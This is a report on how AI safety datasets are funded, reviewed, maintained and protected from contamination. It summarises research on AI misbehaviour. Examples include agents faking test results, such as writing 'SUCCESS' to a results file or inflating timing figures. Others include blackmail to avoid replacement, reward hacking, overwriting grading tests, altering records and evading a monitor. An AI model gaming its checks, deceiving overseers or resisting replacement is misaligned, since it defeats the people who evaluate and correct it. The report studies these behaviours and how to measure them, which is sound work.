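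People may prefer to say in surveys that they work for pleasure or for the good of others, and these surveys leave out everyone who never contributed. Some careers do begin with volunteer work. According to Arcadia Impact (2025), one volunteer on Inspect Evals, a shared collection of AI tests, became the project's main senior engineer on a paid contract within about six months. METR's promise to speed up job applications and Gray Swan's fast-tracked interviews also appealed to people's hope of getting a job.

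People who contribute for enjoyment or to learn are drawn to some kinds of work more than others. In a 2020 survey of nearly 1,200 open source contributors by the Linux Foundation and Harvard University, respondents spent an average of about 2% of their contribution time on security and had little wish to spend more. People learn much more from writing a new test than from repeatedly checking someone else's answers. A safety project that relies on volunteers will probably attract plenty of new material but have more trouble finding people to check it.

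### Awards, badges and rules

An award without money can keep volunteers active. In an experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, published as *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017), Jana Gallus randomly chose some of 4,007 promising newcomers to receive a public award for their contributions. The share who remained active in the following month was about 20% higher among recipients, and some of the effect lasted a year. Most editors use pseudonyms, so the award could hardly have helped their careers.

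Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt gave awards to a random selection of the most active 1% of editors on the English Wikipedia. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (2012), they report that recipients then edited about 60% more than a control group. But when they repeated the experiment with less active editors, the awards didn't make them more productive.

In these experiments, people who had already begun to contribute received an unexpected award, so the results don't show that announcing an award beforehand attracts new contributors. A safety project could still use awards to keep its best volunteers. The Center for AI Safety's *Humanity's Last Exam Dataset Collection Site* lists contributors in a table with the number of their questions that were accepted, which is a simple form of public recognition.

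In January 2014, the journal *Psychological Science* began printing a badge on papers with openly available data, to encourage authors to share it. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell et al., 2016) found that the share of papers reporting open data rose from under 3% before the change to 39% by the first half of 2015. Four comparison journals without badges saw no such rise. Papers with badges were also more likely to have data that other people could find and use.

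*Did Awarding Badges Increase Data Sharing in BMJ Open?* (Anisa Rowhani-Farid, Adrian Aldcroft and Adrian Barnett, 2020) reports a randomised trial at the medical journal that found no benefit from offering badges for data sharing. Researchers were offered a badge for 80 papers and no badge for another 80. They shared data for two papers in each group. With so few cases, the estimate is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.1 to 9.0), but even a large relative effect would have meant only a handful of extra datasets.

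Several differences could explain the contrast. *Psychological Science* introduced badges alongside other reforms, when many psychologists worried that their findings did not hold up, and authors who favoured openness may have chosen to submit there. The *BMJ Open* authors got their offer by email late in the process, when many would have had to tidy their data and perhaps ask patients for permission. A badge may be enough for authors who are already willing to share and have little work left to do.

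Compulsory rules have had larger effects where somebody enforces them. The journal *Cognition* began to require open data in 2015. *Data Availability, Reusability, and Analytic Reproducibility* (Hardwicke et al., 2018) compared papers from before and after the change. The share stating that their data was available rose from 25% to 78%. Some of this data was too incomplete or unclear to reuse, but the share of all papers with reusable data still rose from about 6% to 49%.

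Funders have more trouble because they usually pay before the data exists. The council that managed the settlement money from the Exxon Valdez oil spill required the researchers it funded to make their data public. In *A Funder-Imposed Data Publication Requirement Seldom Inspired Data Sharing* (2018), Jessica Couture and colleagues tried to obtain the data from 315 of these projects, long after the grants had been spent, and succeeded for only 26%. Half of the failures were due to lost contact with the researcher, and 12% to unwillingness to share.

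A conference has more leverage because it can refuse to publish a paper until the data is public, as NeurIPS does. A funder of safety research could similarly withhold the last instalment of a grant until someone outside the project has downloaded the data and run it.

### Why companies release some data and keep the rest

Companies can benefit from other people's work on their tests, even though they don't need publications in the way that universities do. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their internal safety evaluations on each other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's reasons in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Much research on testing for misaligned behaviour happens inside companies, which publish it late or not at all, so researchers miss chances to learn from one another and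 notice blind spots. Designing a simulated scenario also involves too many choices for one team to explore all the useful possibilities.

Around the same time, Anthropic released several sets of test materials. SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Another set contains the scenarios from Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment experiments, in which models at a fictional company could, for example, blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one model to test another, with 111 starting instructions. An expanded version followed in January 2026. If outsiders find flaws in these materials or write better scenarios, Anthropic can use their work too.

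OpenAI has also released data. In May 2025 it published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health with marking criteria written by 262 doctors. In 2026 it released IH-Challenge, the training data on conflicting instructions mentioned in the previous section, which other developers can use directly.

A company that publishes a popular benchmark also influences how people judge its products. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on HealthBench when the benchmark was released. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to want others to adopt the test, though it doesn't mean the test was unfair. The joint exercise suggests that self-promotion isn't the whole explanation. Bowman and colleagues reported that o3 and o4-mini were overall as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better, and that Claude Opus 4 was among the models most prone to extreme flattery. They also warned against reading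 much into the exact scores, because they had chosen their 250 starting prompts fairly arbitrarily.

Reputation can also lead a company to pay for other people's data. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, Scale AI sponsored the prizes for Humanity's Last Exam. Scale AI sells expert data, so a widely used exam written by hundreds of academics was good advertising. As the economist on the blog pointed out, the $500,000 looked small beside the $14.8 billion that Meta paid for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025.

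The same companies have reasons to keep other data private. Internal tests may reveal how they train their models, records of real use contain customers' private conversations, and a test may stop working once everyone has seen it. Sharing also takes extra work, because staff have to make internal tools usable by outsiders. In the joint exercise, Anthropic left out o3-pro because its software didn't work well with the interface that model needed. The exercise let each company learn from the other's tests without either having to publish all of its own.

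Most of the material in these releases comes from invented scenarios or work the company commissioned. Companies can release such material without exposing a customer, and outsiders can improve it. Sharing records of misbehaviour in ordinary use carries more legal and commercial risk and brings a company less in return.

### Which motives lead to new data?

Credit for a paper, co-authorship, curiosity and concern about a neglected language all give people a reason to start work. BIG-bench, OpenAssistant and Aya obtained data that largely didn't exist before they asked for it. Humanity's Last Exam did too, although the organisers also let teachers submit unpublished questions they had already written for their own exams.

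Badges and sharing rules mostly affect data that researchers have already collected. The researchers in the *Cognition* study had run their experiments to write a paper, and the rule changed what they did with the results. This still helps, because reusing data can save another team the work of collecting it. But a rule can't produce a dataset that nobody had a reason to build, and it might discourage some people by adding work to the project.

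Suppose a dataset costs $10,000 to build and another $1,000 to prepare for release. Its maker gains something from the work and from publishing a paper about it, but nothing extra from releasing the data. The only suitable conference introduces a rule that authors must release their data. The effect depends on how much the maker gains:

| Maker's gain from the work and the paper | Without the rule | With the rule |
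|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | Doesn't build it | Doesn't build it |
| $10,500 | Builds it and keeps it private | Doesn't build it |
| $12,000 | Builds it and keeps it private | Builds it and releases it |

If most researchers are like the one who gains $12,000, the rule opens a lot of data and prevents little work, but if many are like the one who gains $10,500, the field will lose some projects. The sharing studies measure only the data that appeared, so they miss projects that people decided not to start. A conference can reduce this loss by making data easier to release, for example with free hosting and tools that write part of the documentation. The hosting sites that NeurIPS recommends already do some of this.

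A company that wants outside research may build a dataset for that purpose, or may only publish one it built for itself. Anthropic built many of its tests for its own use, so its wish for outside research mainly affected whether it published them. HealthBench needed hundreds of doctors to write new criteria, and OpenAI might not have paid for so much work if it had wanted only an internal test. Release dates don't show which happened in a given case. To find out, someone would have to ask the company when it began the work and whether it planned from the start to publish.

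## What does it cost to check and maintain contributed data?

Someone has to check which submissions work, then maintain those as software and models change. Reviewers spend time on bad submissions as well as good ones, so their workload depends heavily on how much unusable material arrives.

### What reviewers have to check

The easiest check is whether a submission runs, and a program can do almost all of it. Entries to Palisade's Misalignment Bounty came in containers, which package a program with everything it needs, so Palisade could start an agent in each one without manual setup.

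The reviewer then has to check whether the stated answer is right. If someone can compute the correct answer separately, a program can compare it with the stated one. Otherwise people have to work through the questions, as the Inverse Scaling Prize's contractors did with samples from the winning tasks.

A model may get full marks by taking a shortcut, even when the recorded answer is correct. In one winning entry that Turtayev and colleagues describe, an agent had to guess a number between one and a million. After six wrong guesses, it wrote "SUCCESS" into the file that reported its results. Palisade was looking for this kind of behaviour, but it would invalidate the score in a test of problem-solving. An organiser can find many shortcuts by running several strong agents and having another model search the logs, but this finds only the shortcuts those agents try.

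It is harder to check whether a task measures what it claims to. Another winning entry asked an agent to time three algorithms and recommend the fastest. The scoring script gave full marks only if the report showed a gap of more than four seconds between the first and the third. The real times were 0.5 and 0.7 seconds, so the agent changed 0.7 to 5.21 and scored 100 out of 100. The entrant had written a flawed script on purpose, but an honest contributor could make a similar mistake, and the script would still run without errors. A language model might flag the problem, but a person has to decide what the task is for and whether the score reflects it.

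Lastly, the reviewer has to decide whether the submission is new. Text searches find copies and close paraphrases but are less useful for spotting an old idea in a new setting, so this check needs someone who knows the field. Palisade told entrants to avoid well-known cases such as cheating at chess.

### The cost of an accepted item

These checks belong in the price of the data:

cost per accepted item = (submissions × review cost + payments) ÷ accepted items

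The Misalignment Bounty received 295 submissions and paid a total of $3,750 for nine of them. If each submission had cost $50 to review (half an hour at $100 an hour, an illustrative figure that does not come from Palisade), reviewing would have cost $14,750. The whole contest would then have cost $18,500, or about $2,056 per winning entry, compared with an average award of $417. About 80% of the money would have gone on reviewing.

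If automation cut the cost of a review to $10, each winner would cost about $744. The cost also depends on which submissions count as accepted. Palisade published all of them, and if researchers could use every one, each would cost $63 at $50 a review.

AI-written submissions change this calculation because they take less work to produce but no less work to review. A 1% chance of $500 may seem worth two minutes of someone's time, but it would not seem worth a week. If 600 such entries had joined the 295 and none had won, each winner would have cost about $5,389, even though Palisade would have paid the same prizes.

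### False reports and too many true ones

Open source projects that pay for reports of security bugs have already faced this problem. One is curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet. In *The pressure*, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. The project began a bug bounty in April 2019, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years more than 15% of reports identified a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did.

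CoClaw, a website that retold the story, cites a July 2025 post in which Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. At a 15% success rate, the team would spend 10 to 80 hours for each vulnerability it confirmed, and at 5%, 30 to 240 hours. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund run by HackerOne and paid for by software companies, covered the rewards, which averaged about $1,150 per vulnerability, but curl's team had to provide the reviewing time itself.

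In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, wrote that some described real bugs but none identified a vulnerability. curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". He blamed careless human reports as well as AI, and suspected that the chance of money was a large part of the explanation.

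Reports to curl fell sharply in February, but the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so some people may not have known where to send them. In March it returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that false AI reports had stopped being a problem, but the number of reports had become one. According to daily.dev's summary (2026), it doubled again, while the share of confirmed vulnerabilities recovered to about 15–16%. Asked what curl had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied that the project had changed nothing and the tools had improved.

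By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four or five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg (2026) recorded in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* that eighteen arrived within 24 hours on a national holiday. Twice as many reports as in 2025, at three times the success rate, would mean about six times as many real vulnerabilities. Each one took less work to find, but the team still had to write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. The cost formula leaves out this later work. Safety datasets need similar work, since someone has to document and package an accepted task before others can use it.

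The maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July but were still overloaded in the autumn. Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that, from 26 October, people had to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where others could help assess and fix them. He accepted that this would give attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws.

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting new submissions on 27 March 2026. HackerOne (2026) explained that AI-assisted research had changed the balance between discoveries and open source projects' capacity to fix them. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* found it unclear whether the concern was false reports or too many good ones. The programme's earlier rules suggest it was too many good ones, because it paid only for vulnerabilities that maintainers had already confirmed, fixed and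 disclosed. A false report could waste a maintainer's time but could not earn a reward. The pause also ended payments at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, because the project had no budget of its own. Node.js still accepts reports, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

Google was mainly worried about false or trivial reports. CSO Online (2026) reported in March that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions to its open source programme, but the Google statement it quoted was narrower. For certain tiers, Google would require stronger proof, such as a reproduction in its own testing system or a fix the project had already adopted. Someone who used AI to find a real flaw could presumably still meet that requirement. Google later asked for short reports with working proof in its Android and Chrome programmes too. It cut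 some rewards but expected to pay out more in total in 2026 than the $17.1 million it paid in 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). Google can pay for reviewers and fixes, which volunteer projects often can't.

Many reports are correct but unimportant. Of the 45 findings from an AI tool's scan of curl, Stenberg (2026) counted five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards. A safety contest could likewise receive hundreds of tasks that run correctly and have right answers but add little to existing benchmarks. Checking that they work would eliminate few submissions, so reviewers would have to spend most of their time judging novelty and value.

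### A contest full of coding agents

Most entrants in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest used AI agents. They had to train a language model that predicted text well. The model and its code had to fit within 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight powerful chips. The contest was in machine learning, not safety, and OpenAI had designed it to be easy to verify. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people in eight weeks.

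The agents made it easier for people to take part and try unusual ideas. They also produced many small variations on the leading entries. When an entry broke the rules and scored very well, other agents sometimes copied its method, so one undetected mistake could lead to a series of invalid submissions. The same could happen in a contest for safety tasks if the organizers publish entries before reviewing them.

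At busy times, OpenAI received hundreds of submissions a day, too many for its staff to inspect. It built a bot to examine them and flag some for human review, but OpenAI independently reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard. This division of work is sensible because a false record misleads everyone who tries to beat it. Safety datasets are harder to sort this way because they usually have no single score that shows which entries need the closest attention.

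### Whom do the remedies exclude?

Organisers can discourage poor submissions in several ways, but each also turns away some people with good ones.

| Remedy | How it reduces reviewing | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage application | Reviewers reject weak designs before anyone builds them | People who have finished data but don't want to write a proposal |
| Second person's test run | A tester catches missing files and unclear instructions | People who work alone and don't know a suitable tester |
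| Deposit | Careless entrants lose money | People with little money or no easy way to pay from abroad |
| Reputation limit | Reviewers see fewer entries from people with no record of good work | Newcomers |
| Automated screening | A program removes or flags entries before a person reads them | People whose work is unusual enough to confuse the program |

Two-stage applications, which AISI used for its bounty, protect contributors from building something nobody wants, but they protect reviewers less well now that a language model can write a plausible design in seconds. Organisers could also ask for a small working sample, which is harder to fake than a design and takes much less time to make than a complete dataset.

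METR's rule that someone else must try a task moves some of the checking to contributors. Stenberg asks for something similar in security reports: a script that reproduces the problem, a suggested fix and an opening paragraph written by a person. He doesn't mind whether AI found the flaw. Such requirements are fairly easy for people who understand their submission to meet, but often hard for those who have pasted in a chatbot's answer. The tester may not be impartial if they share the bounty, so the organiser should repeat a few of the tests.

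Stenberg rejected an entrance fee for curl because international payments and refunds would create more work, and the fee would deter some people with genuine reports. A refundable deposit would be fairer, depending on who gets it back. If Palisade had taken a $20 deposit for the Misalignment Bounty and refunded only the nine winners, entrants would have lost an average of $19.39 in deposits, more than the $12.71 they received on average in prizes. For the deposit to be fair, Palisade would have had to refund everyone who made a serious attempt, and reviewers would have had to decide who qualified.

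After a surge of poor reports over the winter holidays, Node.js began requiring a minimum score on Signal, HackerOne's measure of how well someone's earlier reports turned out. *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (Node.js, 2026) explains that from 19 February 2026, newcomers without a score could not report through HackerOne and had to contact the project's security staff through a chat service instead. The project still received 65 reports in March, compared with an average of about 15 a month over the previous two years, according to the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports it. The limit may have prevented some reports, but it did not bring the volume back to normal.

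A reputation limit could do more harm in safety research, which has no widely used record of people's past contributions. Organisers might use a university post or a published paper as a substitute, which would exclude the students and hobbyists an open contest is meant to reach. Most of curl's reports come from people who have never contributed to the project. Limiting each newcomer to one submission under review at a time would exclude fewer people than requiring a good record.

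Automated screening saves the most time when thousands of entries arrive, but contributors can use AI to revise an entry until it passes. The screening program may also reject good work because it is unfamiliar, which is a particular problem in a search for new kinds of misbehaviour. Reviewers can estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of rejected entries.

Rules about honesty seem to work badly. Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. Requiring proof seems the best of these remedies because it doesn't depend on knowing who or what wrote the submission. It won't help a project that receives more good submissions than it can use, which needs more staff or has to ask for less.

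### Who pays for upkeep?

Reviewing new submissions takes time away from maintaining what a project already has. When curl took a month-long break from security reports in July, its maintainers returned to neglected code and documentation. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, described the relief as almost immediate. Companies with paid support contracts kept their service, but the prospect of the break persuaded no new customers to sign up. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected others to pay, as is common with public goods.

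Arcadia Impact has had similar trouble paying staff to maintain Inspect Evals, a shared collection of AI tests. The collection had over 90 evaluations by September 2025, and its users included AISI, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Many of the evaluations began as research code that their authors no longer maintained. AISI had paid for the upkeep since January 2025. Arcadia Impact asked it to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but the contract for September to November covered only 1.2. The contract was worth £53,000, which for the first time had to include value-added tax.

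The maintainers aimed to respond to bug reports and proposed code changes within three days. They estimated that meeting their targets more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 engineering hours, apparently each week, but they expected to have fewer than 45. One volunteer said that maintainers had reviewed five of his six code changes within three working days, but other users and contributors complained of slow replies.

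Six AISI staff and two from CAISI gave detailed feedback on the evaluations. Some evaluations crashed, and others failed without warning, for example because a tool was set up badly or an agent had cheated unnoticed. Users who didn't trust the results ran their own checks, so several teams repeated the same work. Evaluations that had worked could break when another organisation updated software they relied on. Users also found the evaluations hard to modify and hard to run hundreds of times in parallel.

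Arcadia Impact sought and raised another $50,000 on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, to bring its three-month budget to £90,000 and staffing to about three full-time equivalents. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, provided the last $20,000, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, offered $10,000. Their money covered staffing only until the end of November 2025, and both thought a larger funder should take over in the long term. Hobbhahn suggested funding of hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions.

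### Upkeep or new datasets?

The extra $50,000 was worth about £37,000. AISI expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for each successful task under its bounty, so the same money would buy between two and 12 new tasks, before review costs. If three months of better upkeep kept 13 of the 90 evaluations from failing or losing users' trust, it would have preserved more items than the bounty could buy. This seems plausible given the complaints, but Arcadia Impact's figures don't show how many evaluations the money saved. An evaluation can also contain many tasks, so the case for upkeep is stronger than this count suggests.

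Good upkeep also saves users' time. Suppose eight teams each spend five hours checking the same evaluation. If a maintainer checked it thoroughly in ten hours and published the results, the checking would take ten hours in total instead of 40.

But the new tasks would last longer than three months, while upkeep must be paid for every quarter. At £90,000 a quarter, maintaining the collection would cost £360,000 a year, or about £4,000 for each of 90 evaluations. That includes reviewing and adding new evaluations as well as repairing old ones. This could be a very good use of money for a test that several institutes use before a model's release, but a poor one for a test that every leading model now passes or that nobody runs. Funders should therefore check how much an evaluation is used before they pay to repair it, and maintainers should be free to retire evaluations.

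For datasets that people already use, spending on upkeep probably yields more usable data per pound than another open call for submissions. New datasets are a better use of money when no existing test covers an important risk, but their budgets should include repairs from the start. The Internet Bug Bounty did something similar, giving 20% of each reward to the project that had fixed the flaw. That share was evidently not enough once discoveries multiplied, and more money alone might not have solved the problem quickly, because new maintainers need time to learn the code.

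## How does publishing a test set weaken it?

Even a well-maintained test gives misleading scores if its questions or answers are in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Publishing a test also lets developers train a model specifically to do well on it. With safety datasets, published stories and transcripts of misbehaving models might also teach later models to misbehave. But keeping a test secret makes it harder for outsiders to check.

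### From a public file to an inflated score

Contamination often begins when a researcher puts a test set's questions and answers on GitHub. Other people copy them into their own projects, quote them in papers and discuss the solutions on forums. Web crawlers, which are programs that collect pages automatically, save some of these copies. A developer then removes duplicates and poor-quality pages from the crawled text and trains a model on the rest. If an answer appears often enough in that text, the model may reproduce it during the test instead of working it out.

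Suppose a model can work out a share s of the answers and can recall a share l, spread evenly over the questions it could and couldn't have solved. Its score will be

s + l(1 − s)

because recall only helps with questions the model would otherwise get wrong. A model that can solve 60% of the questions and recall 20% of the answers scores 68%. It would rank above a better model that can solve 65% and recalls nothing.

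A published safety test can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. Some tests measure whether an agent could do something dangerous, such as copy itself onto a new server, and an agent that has memorised the solution will look more dangerous than it is. Other tests measure whether a model behaves well under temptation, and a model trained on a description of such a test may recognise it and behave well only during the test.

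A developer can check for contamination by searching its training data for the test's wording, though this misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders rarely have access to that data, but they can ask the model to complete a question from its opening words, or compare its scores on old questions with its scores on similar ones written after its training ended. They can also look for correct answers that nobody could have worked out from the question. A model that passes all these checks may still have been trained on the test, because training on a text can improve its answers even if it can't reproduce the text.

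### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open source Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write a repair that passes tests it hasn't seen. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after paying software engineers to remove bad problems from an older benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The original repairs were already public when researchers built the benchmark, so a model could learn the answers without seeing the benchmark's files.

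OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the software. If memorization explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score. The best score by any model had risen only six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

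OpenAI tested how widespread this was by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the correct repair and had up to 15 turns to draw out details from each model. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one repair word for word. Gemini produced details of a task's description and repair, including exact line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

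This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much contamination raised their scores. OpenAI published selected examples and did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall.

The audit also found faulty tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and 59.4% had serious flaws. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

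These flaws make contamination matter more. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. A good programmer who picks another name fails, while a model that remembers the original fix passes. Near the top of the scale, where most of the easier tasks no longer separate the models, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory.

### Training to a known test

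A developer can spoil a published test without training on any of its questions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with the blackmail scenarios from Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment experiments, when Anthropic tried to train the behaviour away.

They generated thousands of new situations with the same structure as the test, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to take it. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which included blackmail and sabotaging research, fell from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this data lowered it to about 1%.

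Training on near-copies of the blackmail test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits. Anthropic had used such examples to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations unlike its training, that model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training, so a low blackmail rate had become a poor guide to how the model would behave elsewhere.

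Keeping the original questions secret would not have prevented this, since Anthropic wrote new ones. A held-out set of similar blackmail scenarios would probably have shown the same misleading improvement. The developer needs a test that differs in kind from the training examples. After reporting substantial progress on the original blackmail test, Anthropic explored a broader range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

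A better score after safety training can reflect a real improvement, though. Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These were quite unlike the test, where the assistant itself has to act. About 3 million tokens of them improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies had, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. Test publishers can't tell from the score alone which kind of training a developer used, so it would help if developers disclosed any training on situations modelled on a published test.

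### Could stories about bad AI make AI worse?

Documents about misbehaviour might affect a model even if nobody uses them as a test. The web contains a lot of text in which AI systems lie, scheme and resist being switched off. If a model learns from this text how AI systems behave, it may do the same when a developer asks it to play an AI assistant. Safety researchers add to this text whenever they publish an alarming scenario or a transcript of a model cheating.

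In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an early test of the idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on invented documents which claimed that Claude often exploits flaws in its tasks (reward hacking) but contained no examples of it doing so. In the largest model, these documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%. Documents claiming that Claude never does this lowered the rate to 3.5%. One of the five models did not reward hack more after training on the first kind of document, and Hu and colleagues could not explain why.

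They then put a smaller model through more realistic later training. This removed nearly all the increase in the most serious behaviour, such as overwriting the tests that grade its code, but some small increases in milder behaviour remained. The bad documents totalled 150 million tokens, roughly the length of a thousand novels, and they trained the models on them three times. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, the same documents would make up 0.0015%.

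Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to how a model encounters such text in practice. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. Each model then answered thousands of two-option questions in which one option was misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any training as an assistant. The researchers had generated documents about the situations in the first set of questions but not the second.

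| Material about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about bad behaviour made up about 1% of the training data, far more than published safety datasets are likely to. Even so, they raised the rate by only six points on matching questions and not at all on the others. After both models received the same assistant training, the one trained with these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clearer representation of it. But they found lasting harm in some versions where they added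 the documents late in pretraining.

Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including general discussion of AI and science fiction. A safety researcher who withholds one dataset removes very little by comparison. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and some of the benefit remained after later training.

OpenAI then tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model similar to its o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, compares three versions of the model. One was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions like those in the table, the versions still differed in the expected order, but by less.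 In realistic conversations, both versions trained on extra documents did at least as well as the one that wasn't. On tests of agents, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents, which makes the lack of a clear difference more convincing.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that later training could easily override what such documents teach. Its models assigned trading crews to jobs in an invented world. One model was trained on 190 million tokens about following a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 assignments where the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair and cheapest choices later differed, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing just 164 of the assignments with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter reduced this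 to 13%.

This suggests that a developer's own training can outweigh a great deal of bad text from the web, but also that a few bad examples could do real damage if they entered that training. The public part of METR's MALT dataset has many times more agent runs than the 164 examples that changed the trading model. Developers choose their later training data more carefully than their web text, so an accident is less likely there. They should still be especially careful to keep transcripts of cheating out of this later data unless the labels make clear that the behaviour is bad.

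Exposure to misaligned responses in pretraining might also make bad behaviour learned later spread further. In an artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of pretraining data that showed misaligned responses, then trained each model on bad behaviour in one narrow area. As the share rose from 32.5% to 100%, misbehaviour in other areas roughly doubled on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but barely changed on the easiest. The share in web text is far smaller, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of publishing a single dataset.

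Anthropic has made a stronger claim about its own models. According to The Next Web (2026), its researchers said they believed Claude's blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Two results from Kutasov and colleagues fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. But that training could reduce blackmail whatever its cause. To test the claim directly, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without the text that portrays AI as evil.

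There is good evidence that documents about AI can change a model's behaviour, but only weak evidence that publishing an ordinary safety dataset would make a leading model noticeably worse. The case for secrecy is stronger when a document contains a new idea. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post written soon after Hu and colleagues' experiment, advised against publicising threats that are highly novel, non-obvious or especially catastrophic, but otherwise supported open discussion. Tice and colleagues note that details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. A model might use such a detail even if the document didn't change its general attitudes.

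### Markers, passwords and hidden questions

The easiest protection is a canary string, a unique piece of text that the maker puts in each file. Developers can search for it and remove any document that contains it from their training data. This depends on their cooperation and protects only copies that still include the string. Someone who quotes a question in a blog post will probably omit the string. BIG-bench's files carried a canary string, but OpenAI still found parts of the benchmark in GPT-4's training data and excluded BIG-bench from its published results. The string can also help outsiders detect a leak, because a model that can reproduce it was probably trained on one of the files or a page about them.

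A password gives some protection even when developers don't look for markers. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, comes in an encrypted archive with the password published next to it. Anyone can open the file, but an ordinary crawler saves only scrambled text. A plain zip file is weaker, since a crawler could easily unpack it. Either method fails once somebody uploads the unpacked data elsewhere. An AI agent that can read instructions could also find the password and use it. Passwords also inconvenience people slightly. One person who wanted a protected dataset couldn't find the password, although it was in the setup instructions.

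Free tools such as easy-dataset-share aim to make this sort of protection routine. Tools can also check for automated visitors before allowing a download. This blocks simple scrapers but not a determined person or a sufficiently capable agent, and like a password, it doesn't protect copies made after the download. These measures may be enough for transcripts of misbehaviour, where the aim is to prevent large amounts of text from accidentally being used in training, but they probably aren't enough for a test on which companies compete.

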